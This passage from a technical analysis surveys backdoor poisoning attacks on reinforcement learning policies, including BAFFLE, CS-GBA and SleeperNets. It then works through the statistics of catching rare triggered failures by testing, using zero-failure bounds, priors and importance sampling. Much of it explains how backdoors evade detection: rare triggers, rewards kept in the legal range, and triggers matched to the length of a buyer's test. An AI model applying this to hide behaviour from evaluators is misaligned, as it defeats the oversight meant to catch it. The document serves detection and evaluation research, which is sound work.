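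Further training on clean data did little to remove the backdoors. After fine-tuning for a tenth of the original training length, triggered performance changed by 3.4%, 8.1%, −0.9% and 1.2% on the four tasks. One would expect this if the clean data contain few or no trigger states, because training would then rarely or never correct the policy's behavior in those states.

### Lava worlds and wandering blocks

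Ashcraft and colleagues compare groups of clean and backdoored policies in three tasks besides Colorful Memory. In LavaWorld, the agent must cross a grid to reach a goal, passing through the one gap in a line of lava. The trigger is a numerical shift of the whole observation, which the environment never produces. Randomized LavaWorld scatters ten lava squares over the grid and uses the cross as its trigger. In both tasks, the backdoored policy is supposed to walk into lava when the trigger is present. In the third task, which has wandering blocks, it is supposed to drive to the red circle.

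| Task | Policies | Success in ordinary episodes | Mean reward in ordinary episodes | Attacker's behavior when the trigger is present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | Clean | 98% | 0.90–0.91 | Not measured |
| LavaWorld | Backdoored | 98–99% | 0.91–0.92 | 98% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Clean | 100% | 0.93 | 23–25% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | Backdoored | 100% | 0.93 | 93% |
| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Clean | 99% | 31–33 | 3–4% |
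| Modified Safety Gymnasium | Backdoored | 98% | 31 | 98% |

The near-perfect match in LavaWorld is partly a result of the procedure, because Ashcraft and colleagues stopped training most policies once they passed 98% success in a test of 100 episodes, using the same threshold for both groups. They also did not measure how a clean policy reacts to the shifted observation. Such a large change might well confuse a network without a backdoor, but would be very unlikely to send it into the lava 98% of the time.

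In Randomized LavaWorld, the clean policies' scores of 23% to 25% look surprisingly high for agents that otherwise avoid lava. The scoring method may explain this, because clean behavior was correct when the agent reached the goal without ever seeing the cross, and such episodes presumably count as successes here. A tester measuring triggered return has the same problem, since putting a trigger in the environment doesn't guarantee that the policy sees it.

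The block task gives the fairest comparison because its 80 policies were not selected for success. On this task, the success rate is one point lower with the backdoor, and mean reward is zero to two points lower.

### Attacks from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks try to do the same damage with smaller or less conspicuous changes to the training data. Zhang and colleagues alter only the rewards that the agent learns from, and leave observations and actions as they were. Their summary reports clean losses of 2.18% on Hopper and 4.59% on Walker2D, with triggered losses of 82.31% and 71.27%. But these figures come from two different attack strengths. Results for all six strengths, averaged over five repetitions, look less tidy:

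| Attack strength | Hopper, clean loss | Hopper, triggered loss | Walker2D, clean loss | Walker2D, triggered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 22.64% | 72.08% | 9.02% | 63.78% |
| 0.1 | 23.42% | 68.35% | 3.78% | 60.97% |
| 0.25 | 6.72% | 85.01% | 4.59% | 71.27% |
| 0.5 | 2.18% | 82.31% | 25.57% | 84.87% |
| 2.0 | 6.14% | 85.57% | 20.56% | 83.76% |
| 4.0 | 19.36% | 78.50% | 23.91% | 89.16% |

An attacker who can try all six settings will deliver whichever policy looks best, so the low figures fairly represent what a buyer might receive. They are less informative about how reliably the attack stays hidden. On Hopper, the two weakest settings have the largest clean losses, which is odd if the attack is the only cause. Ordinary training instability could explain much of this pattern.

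Zhao and colleagues published CS-GBA in January 2026. They altered 5% of the data, half of BAFFLE's share, and tested three offline algorithms on the three robot tasks. With CQL, which is designed to be cautious about actions that are rare in its data, their Walker2D policy had a return of 3,430 without the trigger and 452 when the trigger appeared every ten steps. Their Hopper policy's return fell from 1,941 to 33. They put the normal return for this Hopper dataset at about 2,000, so the policy's return without the trigger was only around 3% below normal.

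The same Hopper policy earned a mean return of 1,930 when the trigger appeared every 50 steps. Every full-length episode then contained several trigger states, but the mean return dropped by less than 1%. An attacker who plans to hold the trigger in place for longer can therefore use a trigger that sometimes appears for a single step by chance. Even a reach probability close to 1 doesn't guarantee that a tester will see a loss of return. But if the network has memory, as in Colorful Memory, a single appearance of the trigger can determine how the episode ends.

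Zhao and colleagues also ran the most direct test of how a common trigger value affects the attack. They replaced their trigger with a median value, as in BAFFLE, and left the rest of the attack unchanged. The clean return on Hopper fell from 1,941 to 978. They attribute the drop to median values being so common that the policy confuses normal states with triggered ones.

That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the size of the drop suggests. The same switch reduced clean return by only 7% on Walker2D and 0.5% on Half-Cheetah. Two other changes to the attack, unrelated to how common the trigger was, caused similar drops on Hopper. Clean return fell to 997 with a different method of choosing bad actions and to 937 with twice as much poisoned data. The Hopper policy may just be fragile. Gong and colleagues used median triggers on a better Hopper dataset, and their CQL policy still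 had a clean return of 3,075.

*Adversarial Inception*, a 2025 machine learning conference paper, examines a different check, inspection of the training data. Many earlier attacks insert rewards that the environment could never give. In the Atari game Q*bert, where rewards lie between 0 and 1, two of them produced values as high as 6 and as low as −5. A developer can catch these by flagging any reward outside the legal range, which never flags a legitimate reward. Rathbun and colleagues show that an attack can stay inside the range. They report that the policy took the attacker's action in 100% of triggered cases in multiple environments, with minimal effect on ordinary performance. Their attacker interferes with the training process itself, which requires more access than a data supplier has. Checking reward values is still worthwhile, but passing the check is now weaker evidence that the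 training data is clean.

### What leaks into ordinary episodes

Attacks sometimes lower a policy's return even when the trigger is absent, which can expose them. The largest such drop in BAFFLE's results is on Hopper, where policies trained with the algorithm BEAR lost about 35% of their clean return. Gong and colleagues describe the clean losses in the other combinations of task and algorithm, all less than 6.1%, as minor. They suspect that BEAR itself is the reason for the large drop, because earlier studies found that its results on Hopper vary much more than those of other algorithms. A loss of this size may therefore come from a backdoor, an unlucky training run, or both.

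Backdoors also misfire, as those in Colorful Memory did on similar wall colors until Ashcraft and colleagues trained the agents on near matches. A simple count shows how dangerous this is for an attacker. Suppose that a backdoor with the nine-square trigger also fires when up to k squares have the wrong color, and that all colorings are equally likely:

| Squares that may differ (k) | Colorings that fire the backdoor | Chance per ordinary episode |
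|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 in 10,077,696 |
| 1 | 46 | 1 in 219,000 |
| 2 | 946 | 1 in 10,700 |
| 3 | 11,446 | 1 in 880 |
| 4 | 90,196 | 1 in 112 |

A backdoor that tolerates four wrong squares would fail about once in an ordinary test of 100 episodes. Someone who supplies only data can also include near matches, but has less control over what the network learns.

An attacker needs the trigger to tolerate some noise, because real sensors are noisy. When Gong and colleagues added random noise to BAFFLE's triggers, the average loss fell only from 31.0% to 30.4%. These backdoors must therefore also respond to observations near the exact trigger, so the relevant probability in a test is that of reaching any observation in that neighborhood.

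Failed training is another possible leak. Using a success rate of 95% as the threshold, Ashcraft and colleagues counted how many runs learned each task:

| Task | Clean runs that learned the ordinary task | Backdoored runs that learned the ordinary task | Backdoored runs that learned the hidden task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LavaWorld | 92.2% | 93.1% | 53.8% |
| Randomized LavaWorld | 100% | 83.9% | 13.4% |
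| Modified Safety Gymnasium | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

In Randomized LavaWorld, 119 of 741 backdoored runs failed at the ordinary task, while all 496 clean runs learned it. A developer who knew the task was easy might become suspicious after a few failures. In LavaWorld, the developer would get no such hint, because the ordinary task didn't suffer even though nearly half of the backdoors failed to reach the threshold. A backdoor that misses the threshold counts as failed even if nobody would want to deploy the policy, as with one that walks into lava in 80% of triggered episodes.

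### Comparing clean returns

If poisoning lowers clean return by a few percent, a developer might try to detect it by comparing a policy's ordinary return with what clean training normally produces. Running more episodes measures this policy's return more precisely, but it doesn't reduce the differences between training runs, which can be large even when the data, algorithm and settings are the same.

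In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues trained backdoored policies in six environments, with three random seeds each, and compared their returns with that of a policy trained without poisoning. The averages were between 96.5% and 100% of the unpoisoned return (they capped the figures at 100%). The standard deviations ranged from 0.4 percentage points in a highway merging task to 25.4 in a navigation task with a simulated car, and exceeded 6 points in five of the six environments. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of spread, and these returns come from training rather than a separate test.

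We can use these values to estimate how well comparing returns would work. We assume that returns are normally distributed across runs and that the developer knows the average return of clean training exactly. He flags a policy if its return is lower than that of 95% of clean policies. The last two columns give the chance that he flags a policy with BAFFLE's average clean loss and one with the BEAR policy's clean loss.

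| Standard deviation between runs | Environment it comes from | Clean loss of 3.4% | Clean loss of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 points | Highway merging | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 6.3 points | Car racing | 14% | Nearly 100% |
| 12.9 points | Q*bert | 8% | 86% |
| 25.4 points | Car navigation | 7% | 39% |

A clean policy has a 5% chance of being flagged, and in the lower three rows a policy with a 3.4% loss is barely more likely to be flagged. The comparison works well where training is very consistent or the attack is clumsy. Even then, a flag only shows that the return is low. The comparison can't catch backdoored policies that earn higher returns than clean ones, such as those in Colorful Memory and the best one on Hopper.

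The developer also needs a reference value, and published scores are a poor substitute for his own clean training runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated Gong and colleagues' BAFFLE attack with some of the same algorithms and, like them, used medium-quality Walker2D data. Their clean returns were lower than the original ones by 3% for CQL, 25% for IQL and 29% for BCQ. The differences for IQL and BCQ are far larger than the 3% drop in return that the attack is supposed to cause on this task.

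Averaging over many training runs would help, but it would require much more training. With a spread of 6.3 points and a false alarm rate of 5%, detecting a loss of 3.4% 80% of the time would take about 43 policies trained on the suspect data and another 43 trained on trusted data. With a spread of 12.9 points, it would take about 178 of each. A developer with enough trusted data for this could train the policy on that data instead.

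## How many episodes it takes to see a conditional failure

A backdoor may not show up in the average return, so a developer could instead keep running ordinary episodes until the trigger appears by chance. The number of episodes this takes depends on the reach probability q. Suppose for now that the policy fails in exactly those episodes that contain a trigger state, and that the developer recognizes every failure.

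### The zero-failure bound

An ordinary episode passes without a failure with probability 1 − q. If episodes are independent, n of them in a row pass with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the tester needs this probability to fall to α = 0.05:

$$(1-q)^n = \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-q)}$$

| Reach probability | Episodes for an 80% chance | Episodes for a 95% chance | Episodes for a 99% chance | Time for 95% at one minute per episode |
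|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 161 | 299 | 459 | 5 hours |
| 1/1,000 | 1,609 | 2,995 | 4,603 | 2 days |
| 1/10,000 | 16,094 | 29,956 | 46,050 | 3 weeks |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1,609,438 | 2,995,731 | 4,605,168 | 5.7 years |

Raising the chance of seeing the failure at least once from 95% to 99% takes about 50% more episodes, but a trigger that is ten times rarer takes ten times as many.

Testers rarely know q, so the equation is more useful the other way round. After n episodes without a failure, solving for q gives

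$$q_{\max} = 1 - \alpha^{1/n}$$

A policy whose failure probability is above the zero-failure bound would fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of the same length. After 100 episodes without a failure, the bound is 2.95%, so a perfect score is compatible with a policy that fails about once in 34 episodes. The offline learning papers described earlier test each policy on 10 to 250 episodes. The bound is 26% for 10 clean episodes and 1.2% for 250.

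Since ln 0.05 is close to −3, and ln(1 − q) is close to −q when q is small, the 95% bound is roughly 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" for medical data in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They collected published series of appendix and gallbladder operations, none of which mentioned a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 100, depending on the series. By the rule of three, these limits correspond to about 750 and 25 patients, so surgeons were drawing conclusions from samples similar in size to those in offline reinforcement learning.

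Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) state in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* that it takes at least 1/ε episodes to be confident that a policy's failure rate is below ε. That is the right order of magnitude, but exactly 1/ε episodes is too few for most purposes. A policy that fails on average once in 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of showing no failures in 1,000 episodes, 13.5% in 2,000 and 5% in 3,000.

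### Tests with a few failures, and policies picked for having none

If k of the n episodes fail, the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method finds the failure probability at which only 5% of tests would show k or fewer failures. With k = 0, this gives the zero-failure bound.

| Failures | 95% upper limit after 100 episodes | Episodes that bring the limit down to 1/1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.95% | 2,995 |
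| 1 | 4.66% | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.16% | about 6,300 |

Statistical software often returns a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one. Its upper limit for 100 episodes without a failure is 3.6%. For one failure in 100 episodes, the interval runs from 0.025% to 5.4%, so a tester still can't tell whether such failures happen once in 20 episodes or once in 4,000.

All these limits assume that the developer chose the policy before testing it. Suppose instead that the developer trains 50 policies, each of which fails in 4% of episodes, and tests each one 100 times. There is a 57% chance that at least one policy finishes without a failure. If the developer picks that one, the zero-failure bound puts its failure probability below 2.95%, when it is actually 4%.

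Uesato and colleagues compared 50 policies for a simulated humanoid, saved at different points in training. After 500,000 ordinary episodes, or about 10,000 per policy if divided equally, 36 of the 50 had never failed. Someone choosing by failure rate would have had to pick one of the 36 at random. In a separate run with 160,000 episodes per policy, only two policies had no failures, so at least 34 of the 36 can fail. Uesato and colleagues assumed a failure probability of 1 in 160,000 for the two without failures. They call this conservative, and it is more cautious than assuming zero, but the 95% upper bound is three times as high, at about 1 in 53,000.

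### Colorful Memory again

If all wall colorings are equally likely, we know q exactly for each trigger in the colored corridor and for a nine-square backdoor that also fires when a few colors are wrong.

| What makes the policy fail | Reach probability | Episodes for a 95% chance of one failure |
|---|---|---|
| Three squares | 1/216 | 646 |
| Nine squares | 1/10,077,696 | 30.2 million |
| Twelve squares | 1/2,176,782,336 | 6.5 billion |
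| Nine squares, up to one wrong | 46/10,077,696 | 656,000 |
| Nine squares, up to two wrong | 946/10,077,696 | 31,900 |
| Nine squares, up to three wrong | 11,446/10,077,696 | 2,600 |

If the trigger tolerates a single error, the test is 46 times shorter, so it matters a lot to a tester whether the attacker trained the policy on near matches, as Ashcraft and colleagues did.

Thirty million episodes is a lot, but feasible in this environment. The backdoored policies reach the object in about 8 steps, so the test would take about 240 million steps. Ashcraft and colleagues needed hundreds of millions of steps to train such a policy, so a developer who can train one can also run this test, though most would balk at doubling the compute. Failures nobody planted can also take as much testing as training. One of the humanoid policies fails about once in 110,000 episodes, and a test with a 95% chance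 of showing this would take longer than its training did. Testing for the twelve-square trigger would take more than 50 billion steps. On a physical robot that takes a minute per episode, testing for even the nine-square trigger would take 57 years.

### Averaging returns or counting failures

So far the tester has been counting failures. A return-based acceptance test uses the mean return instead, so it needs many more episodes to detect rare failures.

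Suppose that returns in ordinary episodes have a standard deviation of σ and that the trigger lowers the return by D. The backdoored policy's mean return is then qD below the clean one. The average over n episodes has a standard error of σ/√n. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the tester sets the threshold 1.645 standard errors below the clean mean. For the backdoored policy to fall below this threshold 80% of the time, its own mean must lie another 0.842 standard errors lower. Hence

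$$qD = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \left(\frac{(z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma}{qD}\right)^2$$

with z_α = 1.645 and z_β = 0.842. The table uses σ = 200 and D = 2,000, so the trigger costs ten standard deviations and anyone watching would notice it.

| Reach probability | Episodes for an 80% chance, using the mean | Episodes for an 80% chance, counting failures |
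|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 620 | 161 |
| 1/1,000 | 62,000 | 1,609 |
| 1/10,000 | 6.2 million | 16,094 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 62 billion | 1.6 million |

The number of episodes needed grows as 1/q for counting and as 1/q² for averaging. Under our assumptions, counting flags the backdoored policy whenever a trigger episode occurs and never flags the clean twin. By the coupling argument, no test of the same record can do better.

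The formula for the mean leaves out a few complications, and most of these omissions make averaging look better than it is. For example, trigger episodes increase the variance of returns as well as lowering their mean. At q = 1/100, they double the variance, which raises the number of episodes needed from 620 to about 800. At q = 1/1,000, the effect is only a few percent.

A bigger problem is that the tester has to know the clean mean exactly. If they estimate it from a trusted policy, each of the two policies needs about 124,000 episodes at q = 1/1,000. Even then, differences between training runs would hide the backdoor, because it lowers the mean by only 2 points, less than 0.06% of a clean return of 3,500. Even the most consistent training runs mentioned earlier had a standard deviation of 0.4%.

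The tester may not know σ either. Uesato and colleagues give the standard guarantee for this case, Hoeffding's inequality, which requires only that returns lie within a range of width a. To be sure with probability 1 − δ that the measured average is not too optimistic by ε or more, the tester needs

$$n \ge \frac{a^2 \ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With returns between 0 and 4,000, ε = 2 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 6 million episodes. The guarantee weakens quickly when failures are heavily penalized, because the range has to include their returns. In Uesato and colleagues' example, a car company considers one crash worse than the loss of 100 million miles of good driving. This widens the range by a factor of about 10⁸, so the same absolute accuracy requires about 10¹⁶ times as many trips.

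A large penalty can also make a failure easier to detect from the average return. With 1,609 episodes and σ = 200, the threshold is about 8 points below the clean mean, so a single failure that lowers the return by 13,000 points is enough to push a typical average below it. The average then detects a single failure, as counting failures would, but only if the failure occurs during testing.

### When clean policies fail too

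Counting loses its advantage if the policy also fails for ordinary reasons. In LavaWorld, clean policies fail in about 2% of ordinary episodes, so one failure is no reason for alarm. The tester has to ask whether there are too many failures. If b is the ordinary failure rate and the trigger adds q, the number of episodes needed is approximately

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{b(1-b)} + z_\beta\sqrt{(b+q)(1-b-q)}}{q}\right)^2$$

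With b = 1% and q = 0.1%, this gives 63,000 episodes, almost the same as for the mean return in the example above. When q is small compared with b, the number again grows as 1/q². The tester also has to know b, which again requires finding a suitable clean policy.

In Colorful Memory, even a very low ordinary failure rate would hide the triggered failures. A policy that goes to the wrong object by mistake once in 10,000 episodes would make about 3,000 mistakes in a test of 30.2 million episodes. The nine-square trigger would add three more on average. The total wouldn't look unusual, and no one would watch 3,000 recordings to find the few failures the trigger caused.

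The tester would need fewer episodes if they saved the wall colors from every failed episode and reran them with a different object in the starting room. A backdoored policy should fail again with the same nine colors, whereas many ordinary mistakes should disappear. This takes 3,000 extra episodes and a simulator that lets the tester set the colors. The tester can also separate failures by type. If clean policies fail only by running out of time, a single walk to the wrong object is suspicious, and the number of episodes needed returns to 1/q.

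### What the tester believed beforehand

A 95% bound means that a policy with a failure probability above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance the failure probability is below the bound. To conclude that, the tester also needs a prior, a probability distribution for what they believed about the failure probability before the test.

The usual prior for the failure rate is a Beta(a, b) distribution, which is roughly equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b episodes. After n more episodes with r failures, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r).

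With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), the result is nearly the same as the rule of three. After 100 clean episodes, the failure rate is below 2.9% with 95% probability. With Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard choice for avoiding assumptions, the limit is 1.9%. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that symmetric priors, Beta(a, a), can give almost any limit below the uniform prior's. As a shrinks toward zero, the prior concentrates near 0 and 1, a clean record eliminates the part near 1, and the limit approaches zero. They conclude that such priors are not really uninformative when there are no failures.

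They prefer a prior based on actual knowledge. In their main example, 167 patients have received a new contrast agent, a substance that makes scans clearer, and none has had a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the reaction rate. But the old agent causes such a reaction in 0.15% of patients, and it is reasonable to expect a similar rate from the new one. With a prior that has a mean of 0.15% and 95% of its weight below 0.75%, the limit falls to 0.11%.

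The same approach makes sense for accidental failures in policies if a developer has records of similar policies in similar environments, but it is much riskier for backdoors. Data on the old agent are useful for judging the new one because nobody designed the new agent's side effects to escape a trial of 167 patients. An attacker who finds out how long the buyer's test is can choose a q low enough that the policy will likely pass, so even a long history of clean tests is poor evidence that the policy is safe.

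A prior for this situation needs two separate parts, such as a 1% chance that the policy contains the nine-square backdoor and a 99% chance that it never fails. A clean test of n episodes multiplies the odds of a backdoor by (1 − q)ⁿ. After 100 episodes, the probability falls from 1% to 0.99999%. It takes the full 30.2 million episodes to bring it down to 0.05%. A developer who has no idea what q might be has to spread the 1% over many possible triggers, and the test provides almost no evidence about the rare ones.

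Winkler and colleagues also warn against using an upper limit as a cautious estimate in later calculations. They became interested in the subject when Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three limit as the false-positive rate made her result look less serious. It gave a 1.8% probability that she had a disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average rate implied by their own prior and the data.

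A policy's first failure might be an ordinary mistake or the first sign of a backdoor. If the tester uses the 95% upper limit as the rate of ordinary mistakes, mistakes look common and a backdoor looks less likely than it should. To decide whether to investigate, the tester should use the average of the updated distribution instead. The upper limit is still right for deciding whether a clean record is long enough.

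### What a clean record leaves open

The zero-failure bound applies only to episodes like those in the test. In Colorful Memory, 30.2 million clean episodes would show that the policy rarely fails when wall colors are random, but an attacker who can paint the walls can choose the colors. If trigger episodes are m times as common in deployment as in the test, the bound rises from 3/n to 3m/n. An attacker who shows the trigger in every episode makes m equal to 1/q, so the bound becomes 3/(nq). This bound is informative only if it is below 1, which requires n to be greater than 3/q, and a test that long would probably have included the trigger. Since the tester doesn't know q, a clean record puts no limit on the failure rate under attack.

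If the environment never produces the trigger, as with the shifted observations in LavaWorld, q is zero and no number of episodes is enough to see the failure.

The rule of three should use the number of independent trials, which can be much smaller than the number of steps. In Colorful Memory, the walls keep their colors for the whole episode, so a hundred 8-step episodes show the policy only 100 colorings, and the upper limit on the share of dangerous colorings is 3%. Treating all 800 steps as independent would wrongly put that limit below 0.4%. In the environment with wandering blocks, the arrangement changes during an episode, but only slightly from one step to the next. A long episode there counts as more than one independent trial but fewer than one per step, and the number depends on how quickly the blocks mix.

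The formula also assumes that episodes are independent. A tester who runs the same 100 random seeds every night gets the same 100 wall colorings each time, and after a month still has only 100 distinct trials. Episodes can also depend on one another if the policy has memory and the tester doesn't reset it between episodes. A failure might then require two particular episodes in a row.

Finally, a trigger doesn't always cause a failure. If a policy fails in a fraction h of the episodes that contain its trigger, the tester sees a failure with probability qh per episode and needs 1/h times as many episodes. This increase is small for a reliable backdoor. The lava cross in Randomized LavaWorld has a 93% success rate, so if it appears in one layout in 2,400, the tester needs about 7,700 episodes instead of 7,200, or somewhat more if the agent doesn't always see the cross.

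It matters a lot if h is lower in the test than in deployment. This can happen with the robot policies that lose much more return when an attacker keeps the trigger in place than when it appears for a single step. The bound would then correctly show that accidental triggers rarely cause visible failures, but the developer might easily conclude from this that the policy is safe.

### Deployment on a large scale

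Even without an attacker, a policy usually runs far more often in deployment than in testing. Suppose a company tests a delivery robot in 2,995 episodes without a failure, so that the bound on its failure rate is 1 in 1,000. It then deploys 1,000 robots that each make 100 trips a day. The clean test is compatible with up to 100 failures per day.

We can also use the prior to predict how long a clean record will last. Winkler and colleagues note that with a beta prior, the number of failures in further trials follows what statisticians call a beta-binomial distribution. With a uniform prior, the probability that N more episodes pass without a failure after n clean ones is

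$$\frac{n+1}{n+N+1}$$

After a clean test, the probability that another run of the same length will also be clean is about one half, or 71% with the Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior. A fleet working around the clock would run the equivalent of the company's 2,995 test episodes in about 43 minutes.

A large fleet can also encounter triggers that no practical test would. If 100,000 agents a day walked down corridors with random wall colors, the nine-square trigger would come up by chance about once every 100 days. An accidental failure could expose the backdoor, which is a risk for the attacker and some comfort to the public. But it can also hurt someone long after the attacker has lost interest.

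Engineers who work on safety-critical software have known about this problem for decades. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers don't usually demonstrate rigorously that software in the most critical roles is as reliable as it needs to be. In *"Validation of ultra-high dependability…" – 20 years on*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that requirements of less than one failure in 10⁹ hours prompted their 1993 paper. By the rule of three, it would take 3 billion hours of operation without a failure to support such a claim at 95% confidence. That is about 342,000 years for one system, or 342 years for a thousand systems running in parallel.

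Uesato and colleagues' car company faces a milder version of this problem. In their example, a crash outweighs 100 million good miles, so the car is worth deploying only if it crashes less than once in 100 million miles. They conclude that the company would have to drive at least that far to be reasonably confident. But a car that crashes once per 100 million miles on average has a 37% chance of driving that distance without a crash, so 95% confidence requires 300 million miles without one. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each cover 100,000 miles a year would need three years to drive that far.

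The company would presumably want to improve the driving policy during those three years. But the old version drove those miles, and a retrained network may fail in states that the old one handled well. To reuse any of the old evidence, the company needs an argument that the two versions fail in similar situations. It can't assume that they do if the new training data came from a stranger.

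## Estimating rare failure rates with fewer episodes

An ordinary test needs about 3/q episodes to have a good chance of showing a failure with reach probability q, because nearly all of them run under conditions that the policy handles well. Some statistical methods instead favor test conditions where failure seems likely, then correct the result for that choice. These methods can save many episodes when failures are accidental, but they help with planted triggers only if something guides the tester toward the trigger before it appears.

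### Importance sampling

Suppose the tester can set the conditions at the start of an episode, such as a robot's pose or the shape of a road. Let p(x) be the probability that the environment ordinarily produces conditions x, and let f(x) be the probability that the policy fails from there. The failure rate in ordinary episodes is then

$$\mu = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x)$$

To estimate μ by importance sampling, the tester draws conditions X₁ to Xₙ from a different distribution g, called the proposal. They run one episode from each and record C = 1 for a failure and C = 0 otherwise. Then they multiply each result by a weight, p(x)/g(x), and take the average:

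$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{p(X_t)}{g(X_t)}\, C_t$$

If the proposal makes a condition 50 times as common as usual, a failure there counts for 1/50. The expected value of each term is

$$\sum_x g(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{g(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x) = \mu$$

so the estimate is unbiased. This holds for any proposal with g(x) > 0 wherever p(x)f(x) > 0, which is the condition that Uesato and colleagues state. Since nobody knows beforehand where the policy can fail, it is safer to require g(x) > 0 wherever p(x) > 0. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use this stricter version.

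For a small example, take a delivery robot that falls in 2% of episodes with a wet floor and never falls on a dry one. Floors are wet in 1% of ordinary episodes, so the true failure rate is 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. The tester decides to wet the floor in half of the test episodes:

| Floor | Share of ordinary episodes | Share of test episodes | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Dry | 99% | 50% | 1.98 |

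A test of 1,000 episodes then includes about 500 wet floors and 10 falls. The estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000 = 0.0002, with a standard error of about 31% of the estimate. Ordinary testing would need about 50,000 episodes for the same precision, and 1,000 ordinary episodes would have an 82% chance of including no falls.

But suppose that the robot also falls once in 10,000 dry episodes, which raises the true rate to about 0.0003. About 95% of tests will include no dry fall and report roughly 0.0002. In the other 5%, a single dry fall adds 1.98/1,000, and the estimate rises to about 0.0022. The estimates are still correct on average over many tests, but the tester runs only one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes the same problem in language models. If a proposal gives some failures too little probability, their weights become very large and the variance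 can grow severely.

The rule of three also needs a correction. If the weight is at most w wherever the policy can fail, the policy fails in the test with probability at least μ/w per episode. After n episodes without a failure, the 95% upper bound on μ is therefore about 3w/n. In the example, 1,000 episodes without a failure would give an upper bound on wet falls of 0.006% of ordinary episodes, 50 times lower than an ordinary test of the same length would give. The bound on dry falls would be 0.6%, about twice as high as in an ordinary test, because the tester has moved effort from dry falls to wet ones.

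How should they divide it? If the conditions completely determine the outcome, the ideal proposal draws only failures, each in proportion to its ordinary probability. When chance also plays a part during the episode, Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is smallest with

$$g(x) \propto p(x)\sqrt{f(x)}$$

If two starts are equally common but one is 100 times as likely to lead to failure, that one should therefore appear 10 times as often in the test. Testers need the test because they don't know f(x) exactly, so they have to approximate it.

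### Why near misses matter

The cross-entropy method finds a proposal distribution by adjusting it over repeated batches of episodes. The tester picks a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, starts with the ordinary one, and runs a batch. The tester then scores each episode by how close it came to failure, which in a driving test could be the smallest distance between the car and a wall. The tester keeps the worst tenth, say, and adjusts the parameters to make conditions like these more common, weighting each episode to correct for the distribution that produced it. The next batch uses the adjusted distribution. After several rounds, a good share of the episodes end in failure, and the tester can use the final distribution for importance sampling.

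The method is named after the quantity that each adjustment minimizes, which measures how poorly the adjusted distribution matches the ideal proposal. Angell and colleagues use this quantity to choose among ready-made proposals.

Multilevel splitting doesn't need an explicit proposal. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, give the formula for a score s that reaches τ when the rare event occurs, with levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = τ and L₀ = −∞:

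$$\Pr(s \ge \tau) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \Pr(s \ge L_k \mid s \ge L_{k-1})$$

To estimate how often a simulated humanoid falls, meaning its head drops below 0.7 meters, a tester runs 1,000 episodes and records the lowest head height in each. They set the first level at a height that only the lowest 100 episodes reach, then replace the other 900 with copies of those 100. They make small random changes to the copies' start conditions and reject any change that keeps an episode from reaching the level. The rejection rule also ensures that the copies have the same distribution as ordinary episodes that reach the level. The tester then sets the next level in the same way and continues until the level reaches 0.7 meters.

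If there are six levels and a tenth of the episodes pass each one, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million. With 20 rounds of changes per level, this takes about 100,000 episodes. An ordinary test would need 3 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such failure. Engineers call a version of this method subset simulation.

Splitting can also work within an episode. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) periodically groups partly written responses and shifts the sampling budget toward the more informative ones. A policy tester could similarly save the simulator's state halfway through promising episodes and continue from several copies.

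Cross-entropy and splitting both depend on near misses. If the score only records whether the policy failed, every successful episode gets a 0, and there is no worst tenth to learn from. Uesato and colleagues give this as their reason for not comparing their method with either. They estimate that fitting a good proposal this way would take significantly more than the 300,000 episodes used to train their humanoid. But the agent's reward is proportional to its head height, which gives a natural graded score, so splitting might have done better than they expected. That would depend on whether the humanoid sinks or sways before it falls, or collapses without warning.

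### Learning from weaker agents

Uesato and colleagues also used data from the agent's training. An agent fails much more often early in training, and they assumed that it does so in situations similar to those in which the finished agent fails. For each training episode, they recorded the start conditions, how far training had progressed, and whether the agent failed. In one task they also recorded how much random noise the training procedure added to the agent's actions. They left out the beginning of training, when failures are very frequent, and trained a second network on the remaining episodes to predict the probability of failure.

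The tester uses this predictor's output as f(x) in the formula for the ideal proposal. The tester draws conditions from the ordinary distribution and accepts each one with probability √f(x). This takes little compute because rejecting a condition doesn't require running an episode. If Z is the average of √f(x) over many ordinary draws, the weight of an accepted condition is Z/√f(x).

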